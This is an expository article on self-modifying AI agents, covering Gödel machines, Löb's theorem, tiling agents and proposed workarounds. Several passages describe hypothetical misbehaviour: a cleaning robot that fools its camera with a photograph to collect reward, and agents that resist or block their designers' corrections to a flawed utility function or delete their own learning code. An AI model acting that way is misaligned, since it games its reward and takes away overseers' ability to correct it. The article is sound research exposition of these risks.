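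Errors of knowledge, by contrast, cause no greater worst-case loss when an agent can modify itself than when it can't. Tětek and colleagues show this for an agent that optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor. The agent never installs a version that it judges to be worse, so the bound on its loss does not grow with time. The bound can still be large. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the utility function leads to a loss of at most 2 units out of 100. For an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs, the bound is 99.5 units, and the true worst case is at least half of that.

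The bounds describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will deteriorate this badly. Their model also assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody outside can correct it.

A proof gate would reject a rewrite that merely came within ε of the best option, because the target theorem requires switching to be better than continuing. But if the designer builds discounting into the utility function, the machine can prove it should accept a rewrite that ruins its later performance. If the machine earns one unit of utility per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, losing all utility from step 1,000 onward lowers the discounted total by only about 0.004 units. A rewrite that causes this loss but gains 0.01 units immediately therefore raises the total, and the gate accepts it if waiting offers nothing better. Schmidhuber's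 main example avoids this problem by summing undiscounted rewards until the end of the machine's life.

### A reward that depends on a sensor

So far, the utility function has stood for what its designer wants. In practice the two can differ, for example under Schmidhuber's axiom that adds a reward of 3 whenever two input bits are 11. The axiom assumes that only outside inputs can change these bits, so the machine cannot write 11 into its own memory.

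It can, however, change what the sensor detects. Suppose the machine controls a robot that cleans a workshop, and a camera sends 11 whenever the floor in view looks clean. At present this happens on one step in five, so the machine earns 0.6 units per step on average. With a million steps left, it can expect 600,000 units. A candidate program would tape a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. Installing the program and fixing the photograph in place takes 10,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. After that the camera sends 11 at every step, so the machine earns

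3 × 990,000 = 2,970,000 units.

To prove the target theorem, the machine must also show that waiting is no better. If this is its only source of reward, no program can earn more than 3 units per step. Suppose the axioms also imply that every useful rewrite takes at least 10,000 steps without reward. If the machine waits d steps before making any rewrite, it earns at most

0.6d + 3 × (990,000 − d) = 2,970,000 − 2.4d units.

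The machine loses at least 2.4 units of utility for every step it delays, so it can prove that it should switch now. The floor stays dirty even though the machine's axioms are true and its proof is valid.

The proof is relatively easy because the photograph brings the highest reward the axiom allows. A rewrite that improves the cleaning may be harder to justify. Suppose it also takes 10,000 steps, doubles the time the floor is clean, and removes the proof searcher. It would earn 1,188,000 units, almost twice what the machine can expect with its present software. But if the searcher would otherwise find the photograph program within the next 740,000 steps, waiting for it would earn more, so the target theorem for the better cleaning program is false. Once the photograph is in place, the machine may also be able to prove that it should delete its searcher, since no further rewrite could increase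 its reward.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out either. They note that although a realistic chess agent will keep its utility function, it might alter the chess program to report high rewards for games the agent is not winning. The utility function counts the reward the agent receives, and tampering increases that reward.

### Defining utility over the world

A designer could instead base the utility function on the floor itself. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to maximize that number, it can increase it directly. Omohundro argues that the problem disappears if the utility function describes what one wants to happen in the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* likewise distinguishes agents that maximize reward, and may take over their own reward function, from future systems whose utility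 functions assign value to states of affairs.

Schmidhuber's design allows such a function because u can depend on the state of the environment, Env, as well as that of the machine. The cleaning robot could maximize the number of steps during which the floor is clean. The photograph would lower that number, because it prevents the robot from seeing where the dirt is.

The designer has to define a clean floor in terms of the environment that the axioms describe. If the formula counts dust particles on the floorboards, the robot could raise its score by removing the boards. If it counts dust anywhere in the room, the robot could lock the door so that nobody can bring any in. The designer can exclude these cases, but only after thinking of them.

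The machine also has to infer the state of the floor from its inputs. Suppose an axiom gives a 99% probability that the floor is clean whenever the camera sends 11, with no exception for a covered lens. The machine could then derive that putting up the photograph makes the floor almost certainly clean. Even with a utility function about the right thing, the false axiom would lead the machine to the same rewrite as before. The axioms therefore have to describe how the camera can fail, including failures the machine itself might cause. Omohundro's answer removes the incentive to deceive the sensor if the machine has an accurate model of how the sensor relates to the world.

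Everitt and colleagues' framework permits an intermediate solution, in which utility depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. The robot's formula could withhold credit for a reading of 11 after the robot has covered the camera. The designer would not have to define a clean floor, but would have to identify in advance the actions that make a reading worthless.

### Preserving a goal and having the right one

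Requiring a proof before each self-modification can preserve a goal without showing that the goal was worth preserving. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter", because an intelligent system uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has. In the model of Tětek and colleagues, nothing corrects a perfect optimizer's slightly wrong utility function.

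The gate can also block a correction. Suppose the cleaning robot's designer notices the problem before the photograph goes up and proposes a new version whose utility function concerns the floor. If this version keeps the floor clean on two steps in five, the old formula gives it 1.2 units per step, compared with 3 for the photograph. The machine has no proof that it should adopt the correction, just as it has none for adopting a bogus utility function, because the change would lower its expected reward under its current formula. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to change a badly specified utility function. The gate only restricts changes that the machine makes, so a person with access to its memory could still install the new version. But the machine may be able to prove that it should prevent this, since the old formula gives a low value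 to a future in which the person succeeds.

Everitt and colleagues point out that letting the agent learn its goal from people over time can fail if learning changes the utility function itself. A realistic agent does better by its present function if its later versions keep that function, so it has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. Exploration raises a similar problem. A designer may have the agent try unfamiliar actions to improve its model of the world, but these actions typically lower its expected utility, so the agent may remove the code that makes it explore.

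A designer can avoid the first problem by keeping the utility function fixed and having it refer to what people want. Learning then changes only the agent's beliefs about how to satisfy that function, and the agent has a reason to keep learning because better information helps it do so. The designer still has to write a formula for what people want, and axioms that relate the formula to what people say and do. If the formula only counts how often people report being satisfied, the agent can raise its utility by influencing the reports, much as the cleaning robot did with the photograph.

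## Löb's theorem and the trust an agent can place in its successor

People usually trust a proof gate because the agent acts only on what it has proved, and its axioms are true, so whatever it has proved is also true. An agent that builds a successor with the same kind of gate would need the same argument to trust it, but Löb's theorem implies that the agent cannot carry out this argument within its own formal system.

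Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They treat self-modification as a special case of building another agent, because a program that rewrites itself builds a successor on its own hardware and hands over control. Most rewrites should leave most of the program unchanged, so they look for a design that approves successors very similar to itself. They call this property tiling, because the design repeats like the pattern on a tiled floor.

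### The step from proof to truth

Suppose a parent agent has a goal G, which any outcome either meets or fails to meet. It takes an action b only if it has proved, in a formal system T, that b leads to G. It is considering whether to build a successor with the same goal, the same system T and the same rule. If the successor finds no proof, it does nothing, which is harmless. The parent would like to reason as follows:

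1. Whenever the successor takes an action b, T has a proof that b leads to G. (The parent can establish this by reading the successor's code.)
2. If T has a proof that b leads to G, then b does lead to G.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes leads to G.

Line 2 is the step from "the successor proved it" to "it is true". A designer who trusts T will accept this step. But the parent acts only on proofs in T, so it must prove line 2 in T for every action b the successor might take.

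An example adapted from the paper shows what goes wrong. Two registers hold whole numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12. An agent receives $20 for entering the right pair, receives $0 for entering nothing, and loses $1,000 for entering a wrong pair. The parent's goal is to avoid a loss. The successor will enter a pair only after proving in T that it has the right sum and product. The right pair is 2 and 6, so building the successor looks like a safe way to earn $20.

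To prove that the successor is safe, the parent has to rule out every wrong pair, such as 3 and 5, which add up to 8 but multiply to 15. The successor would enter this pair only if it found a proof in T that 3 × 5 = 12. For this pair, line 2 becomes "if T has a proof that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12". Since T can prove that 3 × 5 is not 12, this amounts to the claim that T has no such proof. Any such proof would contradict what T already proves, so the parent would have to prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The parent therefore cannot use this argument to rule out even an elementary mistake in multiplication.

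### Löb's theorem

The wrong pair was a special case, because T could refute the statement in question. Löb's theorem covers all statements, including those that T can neither prove nor refute. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) traces the theorem to a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof", and Henkin asked about one that amounts to "this sentence has a proof". Löb's theorem implies that Henkin's sentence does have a proof.

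In the theorem, φ stands for any statement in the language of T, → means "if … then", and ↔ means "exactly when". The formula □φ means "T has a proof of φ". It is itself a statement in the language of T, because numbering all finite texts turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers.

Löb's theorem: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if I have a proof of φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. The proof of the theorem relies on three facts about standard formal systems:

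- (a) If T proves a statement φ, then T also proves □φ. Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, which T can reproduce.
- (b) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of "if φ then ψ" to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ. This is fact (a), proved inside T.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to its own provability. For any φ, Gödel's methods supply a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T has a proof of L, then φ". Each of the following lines is a theorem of T, provided that the first one is:

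1. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
2. L ↔ (□L → φ). This is how L was constructed.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)). Apply fact (a) to one direction of line 2.
4. □L → □(□L → φ). Apply fact (b) to line 3.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ). Apply fact (b) again.
6. □L → □□L. This is fact (c).
7. □L → □φ. Combine lines 5 and 6.
8. □L → φ. Combine line 7 with the assumption in line 1.
9. L. By line 2, L is equivalent to line 8.
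10. □L. Apply fact (a) to line 9.
11. φ. Combine lines 8 and 10.

Lines 2 to 7 hold for every φ, whether φ is true or false. The proof uses the assumption only at line 8, to infer φ from "φ has a proof".

To apply the theorem to the parent, let φ be the statement that action b leads to G. If T proved line 2 of the parent's argument for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every action leads to G, and the gate would accept any action. If T is sound, it can prove line 2 only for actions that it can already prove lead to G. In the register example, T can show that a proof that 2 and 6 are right has a true conclusion, because it can do the multiplication, but it cannot show this in general for whatever the successor might prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

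The difficulty is no smaller when the successor is an edited version of its parent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a self-modifying agent cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. Yet it needs such an assurance, because a successor with inconsistent axioms could prove that any action achieves the goal.

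Ahrenbach shows that the problem also extends beyond arithmetic. The proof uses only facts (a) to (c) and a self-referential sentence. Common logics of knowledge satisfy all three facts if one reads □φ as "the agent knows φ", and they also have the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can consider sentences such as L, Löb's theorem then implies that it knows every statement, including the false ones.

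The Löbian obstacle differs from the limit that Moser and colleagues derive from self-referential programs. A proof gate avoids that limit by missing some improvements, and the Löbian obstacle implies that these can include ordinary successors that its designers would approve at once.

Limiting the length of proofs does not by itself remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem, due to Critch, to analyse a program that cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate only if each finds such a proof about the other, and the bounded theorem shows that they do once the length limit is large enough. By the same reasoning, a single proof that T's proofs within any given length limit are correct would yield short proofs of false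 statements. For one particular limit, the agent could in principle check every text up to that length for a contradiction, but the number of texts grows exponentially with the limit.

### Why the chain of successors runs out

A stronger system can prove that whatever T proves is true, although T cannot prove this about itself. Let T₀ be an ordinary system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ have the same axioms plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ add to T₁ the principle that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on. A parent that uses T₁ can prove line 2 of the argument for a successor that uses T₀.

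The successor must then use a weaker system than its parent. Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014) describes an agent that starts with T₇. It can rewrite itself to use T₆, then T₅, and so on down to T₀. After seven rewrites, it can no longer use this argument to justify another, even one that leaves its code almost unchanged.

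Starting at a higher level only postpones the end, even if that level is infinite. Ordinals continue the count beyond the finite numbers, and the smallest infinite ordinal is ω. The system T_ω combines the axioms of all the finite levels T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, so an agent that uses it can trust a successor at any finite level. The agent starts with no fixed limit on the number of rewrites, but its first rewrite sets one, because it has to choose a particular level for its successor. If it chooses level one million, the successor can justify at most a million further rewrites. An agent that starts at ω + 3 can move down to ω + 2, ω + 1 and ω, but then it also has to choose a finite level. The rewrites eventually run out from any starting level, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

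A series of supposed improvements would also weaken the agent's mathematical reasoning at every step. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching creature that grows new heads after each cut. The player always wins, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. A larger system, which adds the principle that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, can prove the general result. If a parent uses the larger system and builds a successor that uses only Peano arithmetic, the successor cannot prove the general result, though its parent could.

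### Trust without predicting every action

In the register example, the parent can easily avoid the obstacle. It can solve x² − 8x + 12 = 0 to find that the two numbers are 2 and 6, then trace the successor's program step by step to prove that the successor will enter exactly this pair. It then needs no general principle about what T proves. But a parent that can do this hardly needs the successor, since it could enter the pair itself.

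Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt what they call the Vingean principle, which holds that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting each of its actions. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who observed that authors cannot work out what characters more intelligent than themselves would do. Similarly, anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess program could play as well as the program, but a weaker player can still have good reasons to expect the program to win. Under the principle, the parent may prove general facts about the successor, such as that its motors never move until its checker has accepted a proof, but it may not base its trust on knowing which action the successor will take.

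MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced another paper by Fallenstein and Soares on this problem, which they call "Vingean reflection". *A simple model of the Löbstacle* explains that an agent needs some general trust in its successor because it cannot rule out bad decisions by modeling them individually unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent than the agent.

People routinely prove facts about real programs without encountering Löb's theorem. Suppose an agent wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. A proof that both routines return the same list describes what the code does to the list, and it never has to assume that something is true because it is provable. Such a proof isn't available for the millionth program in a series of rewrites, whose code does not exist yet and may use methods that the parent does not know. Since the parent cannot examine that program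 line by line, it would have to argue that every version in the series approves only safe successors. This argument again has to infer that a statement is true because a later version proves it.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares study the obstacle in an agent that has a default action for each situation, such as doing nothing. A part of the agent called the suggester may propose a different action a. The designers hope that the suggester is clever, but they do not fully trust it, so it must supply a proof in T that

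EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, d).

Here o is what the agent has observed, d is the default action and EU is expected utility. The agent checks the proof, then takes action a if the proof is valid and d if it is not. If everything T proves is true, the agent never does worse in expectation than it would by taking d.

Suppose the suggester proposes a rewrite that produces another agent of the same design, with defaults at least as good as the old ones. The new agent will either take its default action or follow a suggestion that comes with a proof in T. To show that those suggestions will do no harm, the present agent must prove that whatever T proves is true. It cannot prove this, so it cannot justify the rewrite.

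One could simply add the principle to T as an axiom. By Löb's theorem, the resulting system is inconsistent, which already makes it useless for a proof gate. Fallenstein and Soares also describe a more intuitive failure, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a certain button to be pressed at some time, and it does not matter when. At each step it can press the button, which is its default action, or do nothing and remain exactly as it is. It reasons as follows:

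1. If the agent does nothing now, the same program will face the same choice at the next step.
2. At that step, it will press the button unless it has a proof that the button will be pressed even if it does nothing again.
3. By the new axiom, such a proof would be correct.
4. In either case the button will be pressed, so doing nothing now is as good as pressing it.
5. The agent therefore does nothing.

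The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. With ordinary ZFC, the agent cannot take step 3, so it has no proof that waiting is acceptable and presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that ZFC avoids the paradox through the Löbian obstacle, and that a good remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The paradox does not depend on the details of formal proofs. Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it has almost the same problem. The informal argument depends on the agent's goal and decision rule. A known deadline would block the argument, because at the last step there is no later version to rely on. A rule that the agent must press unless another action is strictly better would also block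 it, since waiting is at best as good as pressing.

### Whether the Gödel machine is affected

Fallenstein and Soares argue that both sides of the problem are relevant to the Gödel machine, which they describe as an agent of the kind above that continues as a Gödel machine by default. If it considers rewriting itself as another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it cannot prove that those axioms are consistent. It would have to accept weaker axioms with each rewrite.

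Fallenstein and Soares also see a difficulty with the other half of the comparison, the value of continuing unchanged. The target theorem requires switching to be strictly better than continuing, so the machine needs an upper limit on that value. But it cannot rule out that its present axioms are inconsistent. If they were, the unchanged machine might by chance use a contradiction to "prove" that it should switch to the best possible program, and then install it. They conclude that the machine cannot prove that any switch is strictly better than leaving itself as it is.

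In 2006, seven years before the tiling paper, Schmidhuber responded to the worry that later self-changes could be destructive. He pointed out that a target theorem already takes them into account. This is true if the axioms are sound, but it applies only once the machine has a target theorem. Fallenstein and Soares ask whether the machine can ever obtain one, which depends on whether the proof has to assume that the machine's later proofs will be correct.

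The machine can sometimes justify a switch without any claim about its own consistency. In the earlier example of a candidate that earns reward twice as fast, two axioms limited how much any program could earn and how quickly the machine could install it. These limits apply to every program the machine might install, including one that it installs because of a contradiction, so they put an upper limit on the value of continuing. If the candidate has no proof searcher, the machine can calculate the candidate's earnings directly from its code and the reward axioms. It can then prove the target theorem by comparing those earnings with the upper limit.

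If the candidate keeps its proof searcher, however, the machine must rule out that the candidate will later derive a contradiction, use it to "prove" that a worthless program is better, and install that program. Unless some axiom limits the damage, the machine must establish that the candidate's axioms are consistent. It may therefore be able to prove that it should install the version without a proof searcher, but not an otherwise identical version that could go on improving itself.

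Schmidhuber's example of an easy improvement, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, raises the same difficulty. Finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they justify are good, and the machine has no general proof that they will be. If its axioms were inconsistent, the faster searcher might lead it to a harmful rewrite earlier. A machine with a limited life could in principle trace every step its searcher will take, if it could also predict its inputs, but the tracing would use up the time that the faster subroutine was supposed to save.

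Adding an axiom that the old system is consistent would help with one rewrite. The machine would then be using a stronger system, and trusting a successor with that same system would require another axiom, so the same descending chain arises.

The Löbian obstacle does not contradict the theorem that any switch the machine makes is globally optimal, since that theorem covers only switches for which the machine finds a proof. Schmidhuber acknowledges that some improvements are unprovable, and the obstacle adds a more ordinary example, a faster version of the machine with the same design.

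### Would a fixed checking rule be enough?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, whose agents reason by formal proof, present the obstacle as a gap in the theory of how a rational agent could approve copies of itself. They do not claim that it will block the development of AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI has succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, which copes far better with an uncertain world. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but consider it a natural one for reasoning about source code. They expect self-improving systems to use something like it wherever they need very high confidence in a rewrite. A system that accepts rewrites on weaker evidence avoids having to prove line 2, but gives up the assurance that line 2 was supposed to provide.

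A more direct objection is that the designers could keep the checking rule fixed by placing the proof checker and the axioms where the agent cannot edit them, and requiring every later version to send its actions through that checker. To approve a successor, the agent would only have to prove that the new code does not alter or bypass the checker. Because this is a fact about the code, the proof does not have to assume that provable statements are true. Designers who trust T could then trust the whole series of agents, even though no agent in the series could prove that T is sound. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions a restriction of this kind, limiting which parts of its source code the machine can rewrite.

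In some tasks the checker does not need proofs. In the register example, the successor could add and multiply the two numbers and compare the results with 8 and 12 before entering the pair. The parent can prove that the routines for adding and multiplying are correct for all whole numbers, so it can rule out a wrong entry without predicting which pair the successor will enter.

The fixed rule is therefore a reasonable solution if the checker is good enough from the beginning. However, the agent can never improve the checker or adopt stronger axioms, so it gives up the Gödel machine's ability to rewrite all of its software. The agent also needs one rule for editing itself and another for everything else. It requires a proof that its other actions will achieve G, but it can prove only that a successor will use the checker, not that the successor's actions will therefore achieve G.

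The boundary between these rules may also be hard to maintain. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want an agent to treat its own program as an ordinary part of the world. If a rule only forbids the agent to edit its checker, the agent could still build a separate machine that has no checker, or one that edits the agent's checker from outside. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover everything the agent builds. A simple machine might be easy to verify directly, but if the machine reasons and makes its own decisions, the agent again has to decide whether to trust what another reasoner will prove.

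## Proposed ways around Löb's theorem

If an agent could prove that whatever it proves is true, its formal system would be inconsistent and it could accept any successor. Without some substitute for that principle, it may reject good successors. Moser and colleagues describe research on tiling as a search for conditions that avoid both outcomes. Some proposals weaken the principle, and others replace proof with probability.

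### Theories that vouch for the next in line

The chain of successors ended because each theory could prove only weaker theories sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling paper describes an infinite sequence of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, that never gets weaker. They all contain the same basic axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, and each can prove that the next one's theorems are true. The parent uses T₀, its successor uses T₁, and so on.

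The simplest form of this idea fails. The theories differ only in their indices, so T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. Since T₀ also proves that the theorems of T₁ are true, it can prove that its own theorems are true, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore add a condition ψ(n), which guards each step:

if ψ(n), then (if Tₙ₊₁ has a proof of φ, then φ).

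The condition ψ(n) means that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. An agent can verify this for any particular n by decoding it and checking the result. The agent in generation 5, for example, checks the number 5 and can then prove that its successor's theorems are true. But raising all the indices at once requires ψ(n) to hold for every n, which is equivalent to the consistency of ZFC, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that.

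Unfortunately, each theory can also prove that it would be inconsistent if ψ(n) held for every n. It therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, i.e. that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume, every theory in the sequence is consistent but unsound.

Such a false theorem can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent that uses one of these theories wants a button pressed, as in the procrastination paradox. It considers searching through all texts for a contradiction in ZFC and pressing the button as soon as it finds one. The agent can prove that the search will end, and therefore that the plan achieves its goal, but it would actually search forever.

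### A counter with an unknown value

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second construction, called parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory for all generations. The theory contains a symbol k, which stands for a whole number that the axioms do not specify. It has this additional principle:

if k > 0 and the theory has a proof of φ, then φ is true with k − 1 in place of k.

Suppose that every agent must prove that its actions will cause no damage for k steps. If k is 0, there is nothing to prove. If k is above 0 and the successor has such a proof, the parent can conclude that the successor's action will cause no damage for k − 1 steps. The parent can check directly the one step it takes to build the successor, which brings the total to k steps, so the parent meets the same standard as its successor.

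The theory is consistent whatever number k stands for. With k = 0, the new principle has no effect. If all the axioms are true with k = n, then so are all the theorems, which is what the principle means when k = n + 1. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of k. A designer who follows this argument can conclude that the agents will cause no damage for any number of steps.

The agent cannot draw this conclusion because k might be 0, so it cannot prove that its actions are safe for even one step. It works towards a time limit of unknown length, and it is unclear what believing in such a limit would mean for an agent that makes real decisions.

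### Acting on what is assertible

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, by the mathematician Nik Weaver, changes what an agent must prove before it acts. Suppose an agent may act once it has proved φ, and it builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same formal system. When the assistant reports a proof of φ, the agent knows that φ is provable but cannot infer φ. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

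One could let the agent act on "φ is provable" as well as on φ. This solves the problem with the assistant, but not a related one. An agent may need to know that something holds for every number n, and it may be able to prove that each case is provable but not prove the general statement. One such statement is "No number encodes a proof of a contradiction in this system."

Weaver introduces a weaker notion than truth. Let Wφ mean that φ is assertible, which is to say that someone could give a perfect rational justification for it. The axioms include these three:

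- If φ, then Wφ.
- If Wφ and W(φ → ψ), then Wψ.
- If every case of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement.

The system has no axiom that leads from Wφ back to φ, and it does not assume that every statement about W is either true or false. Both omissions are necessary. Suppose a sentence L is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then it is assertible by the first axiom, which contradicts L, so the system proves that L is false. If the system also had a rule that assertible statements are true, it would follow that L is not assertible. This is equivalent to L, so the system would be inconsistent.

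Weaver then adds an axiom that the system's own axioms are assertible. Each step of a proof leads from assertible statements to another assertible statement, so the system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible, which does not violate Gödel's theorem because it does not prove consistency itself. Finally, Weaver changes the rule for acting so that Wφ permits any action that φ permits, which makes the assistant's report enough to act on.

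The designers still have to rely on soundness. Weaver shows that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the extended system never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that one is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is itself consistent, but its extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so an agent built on that extension would have permission to do anything.

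A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve than an assistant that only proves theorems, because the parent has to trust all the successor's future decisions in advance. Weaver's solution lets each agent act on a proof that its goal G is assertible several times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that G". The parent needs κ₁ repetitions and its successor κ₂, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. When the successor has a proof that an action makes G assertible κ₂ times over, the parent infers that this conclusion is itself assertible, which adds the one further repetition the parent needs.

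For an endless line of agents, κ₁ must be one more than κ₂, κ₂ one more than κ₃, and so on. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these conditions. But one can satisfy any finite number of them by starting high enough, so the axioms are consistent. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He says both this solution and those of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff have a "nonstandard" character, and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem.

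Ahrenbach constructs two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the Löbian obstacle. Using them means giving up the standard logics, on which most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy depend.

### A program that must say yes to chocolate

A small model makes it easier to compare rules for choosing a successor. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a writer using the name cousin_it imagines a program X that has to answer one of two questions. Someone either offers X chocolate or shows it the source code of a program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those successors accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. For simplicity, X can find out at once whether Peano arithmetic proves a given statement.

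Three simple programs win. All of them say yes to chocolate, but they accept different successors:

- The first accepts none, so it can never improve.
- The second accepts only exact copies of itself, so it rejects a program that differs by a single comment.
- The third accepts any program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner. This seems the most sensible rule, but because of the Löbian obstacle the program rejects itself.

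A fourth program, X, accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts itself, since the statement is trivial when Y is X. But it also accepts every other program, including one that refuses chocolate. Suppose the required proof exists for some Y. Then X accepts Y, and because winners accept only winners, Y is a winner if X is. Peano arithmetic can formalize this reasoning, so it proves that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable, whatever Y does.

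The fifth program, X, compares how many steps programs take to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself and every program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner.

This program, X, wins if Peano arithmetic is sound. X answers yes to chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. Every successor it accepts therefore cannot lose in one step, so X cannot lose in two. Its successors then cannot lose in two steps, so X cannot lose in three, and so on for any number of steps.

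Löb's theorem causes no problem here because X's acceptance of Y implies too little to repeat the derivation that ruined the fourth program. If X accepts Y and X cannot lose in ten steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose in nine, and the derivation requires ten.

Wei Dai suggested another version, in which X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X would also accept. X again accepts itself. But the range of acceptable successors can never grow from one generation to the next, so X would reject a program that judged successors better and recognised some good ones X had missed. According to cousin_it, the fifth program accepts at least one program that Wei Dai's version rejects.

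### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to the third program, which accepts only proven winners, and redefines a winner. Let T be the theory in which the programs search for proofs, and call a program good if every chain of successors starting with it says yes to chocolate. T cannot prove that the third program is good, because T would have to prove that every program it can prove good really is good.

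Payor's new definition is as follows:

X is good* if X says yes to chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, T has a proof that Y is good*.

The definition refers to itself, but only inside a claim about what T can prove, and the methods behind Gödel's self-referential sentences make this legitimate. The new program accepts Y if T has a proof that Y is good*. To show that the program itself is good*, T has to prove that it says yes to chocolate, which is obvious from the code. T also has to prove this:

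if T has a proof that Y is good*, then T has a proof that Y is good*.

The two halves of the statement are identical, so T proves it immediately, and the program accepts itself. The program also accepts the third program and everything the third program accepts.

According to Payor, the original program tried to prove in advance that all future proofs are correct. The new one proves only that whenever a successor is considered, there will be a proof in its favour at that time. Inferring good from good* still requires assuming that T is sound. The designers can make that assumption, but the program cannot, much as with a fixed proof checker that every successor has to use.

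Payor calls the result brittle and notes that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier. The program rejects a successor with a slightly weaker requirement, a proof that a proof exists. To approve that successor, T would have to infer that Y is provably good* from the fact that this is provably provable, which T cannot do in general. The method works for the chocolate program because its rule for accepting successors exactly matches the definition of good*.

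In both versions of the model, every program must say yes to chocolate itself and cannot leave this to a later generation. A rule's success here therefore does not show that it would avoid the procrastination paradox.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

In the discussion of Payor's post, a commenter asked whether accepting a small chance of failure in each generation would help. If the chance in generation n is at most 0.01/2ⁿ, for example, the chances add up to at most 0.01, so the endless chain succeeds with probability at least 99%. Payor replied that one would first need a reason to trust the probabilities on questions of safety.

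*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. One step in the theorem's proof derives ψ from proofs of "if φ then ψ" and φ. When these premises are only probable, ψ can be less probable than either of them. If both have a probability of 0.9, the probability of ψ may be as low as 0.8.

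Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out a form of probabilistic self-knowledge in the same year. They assign a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ of a language that can also talk about P. Their reflection principle is this:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The system is thus certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. In a variant of the liar paradox, let D be the sentence "the probability of D is less than 0.5". If P(D) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of this, and hence of D, so P(D) would be 1. If P(D) were above 0.5, the system would be certain that D is false, so P(D) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(D) must be exactly 0.5. The system is certain that P(D) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it assigns a probability of only 0.5 to P(D) being below 0.5.

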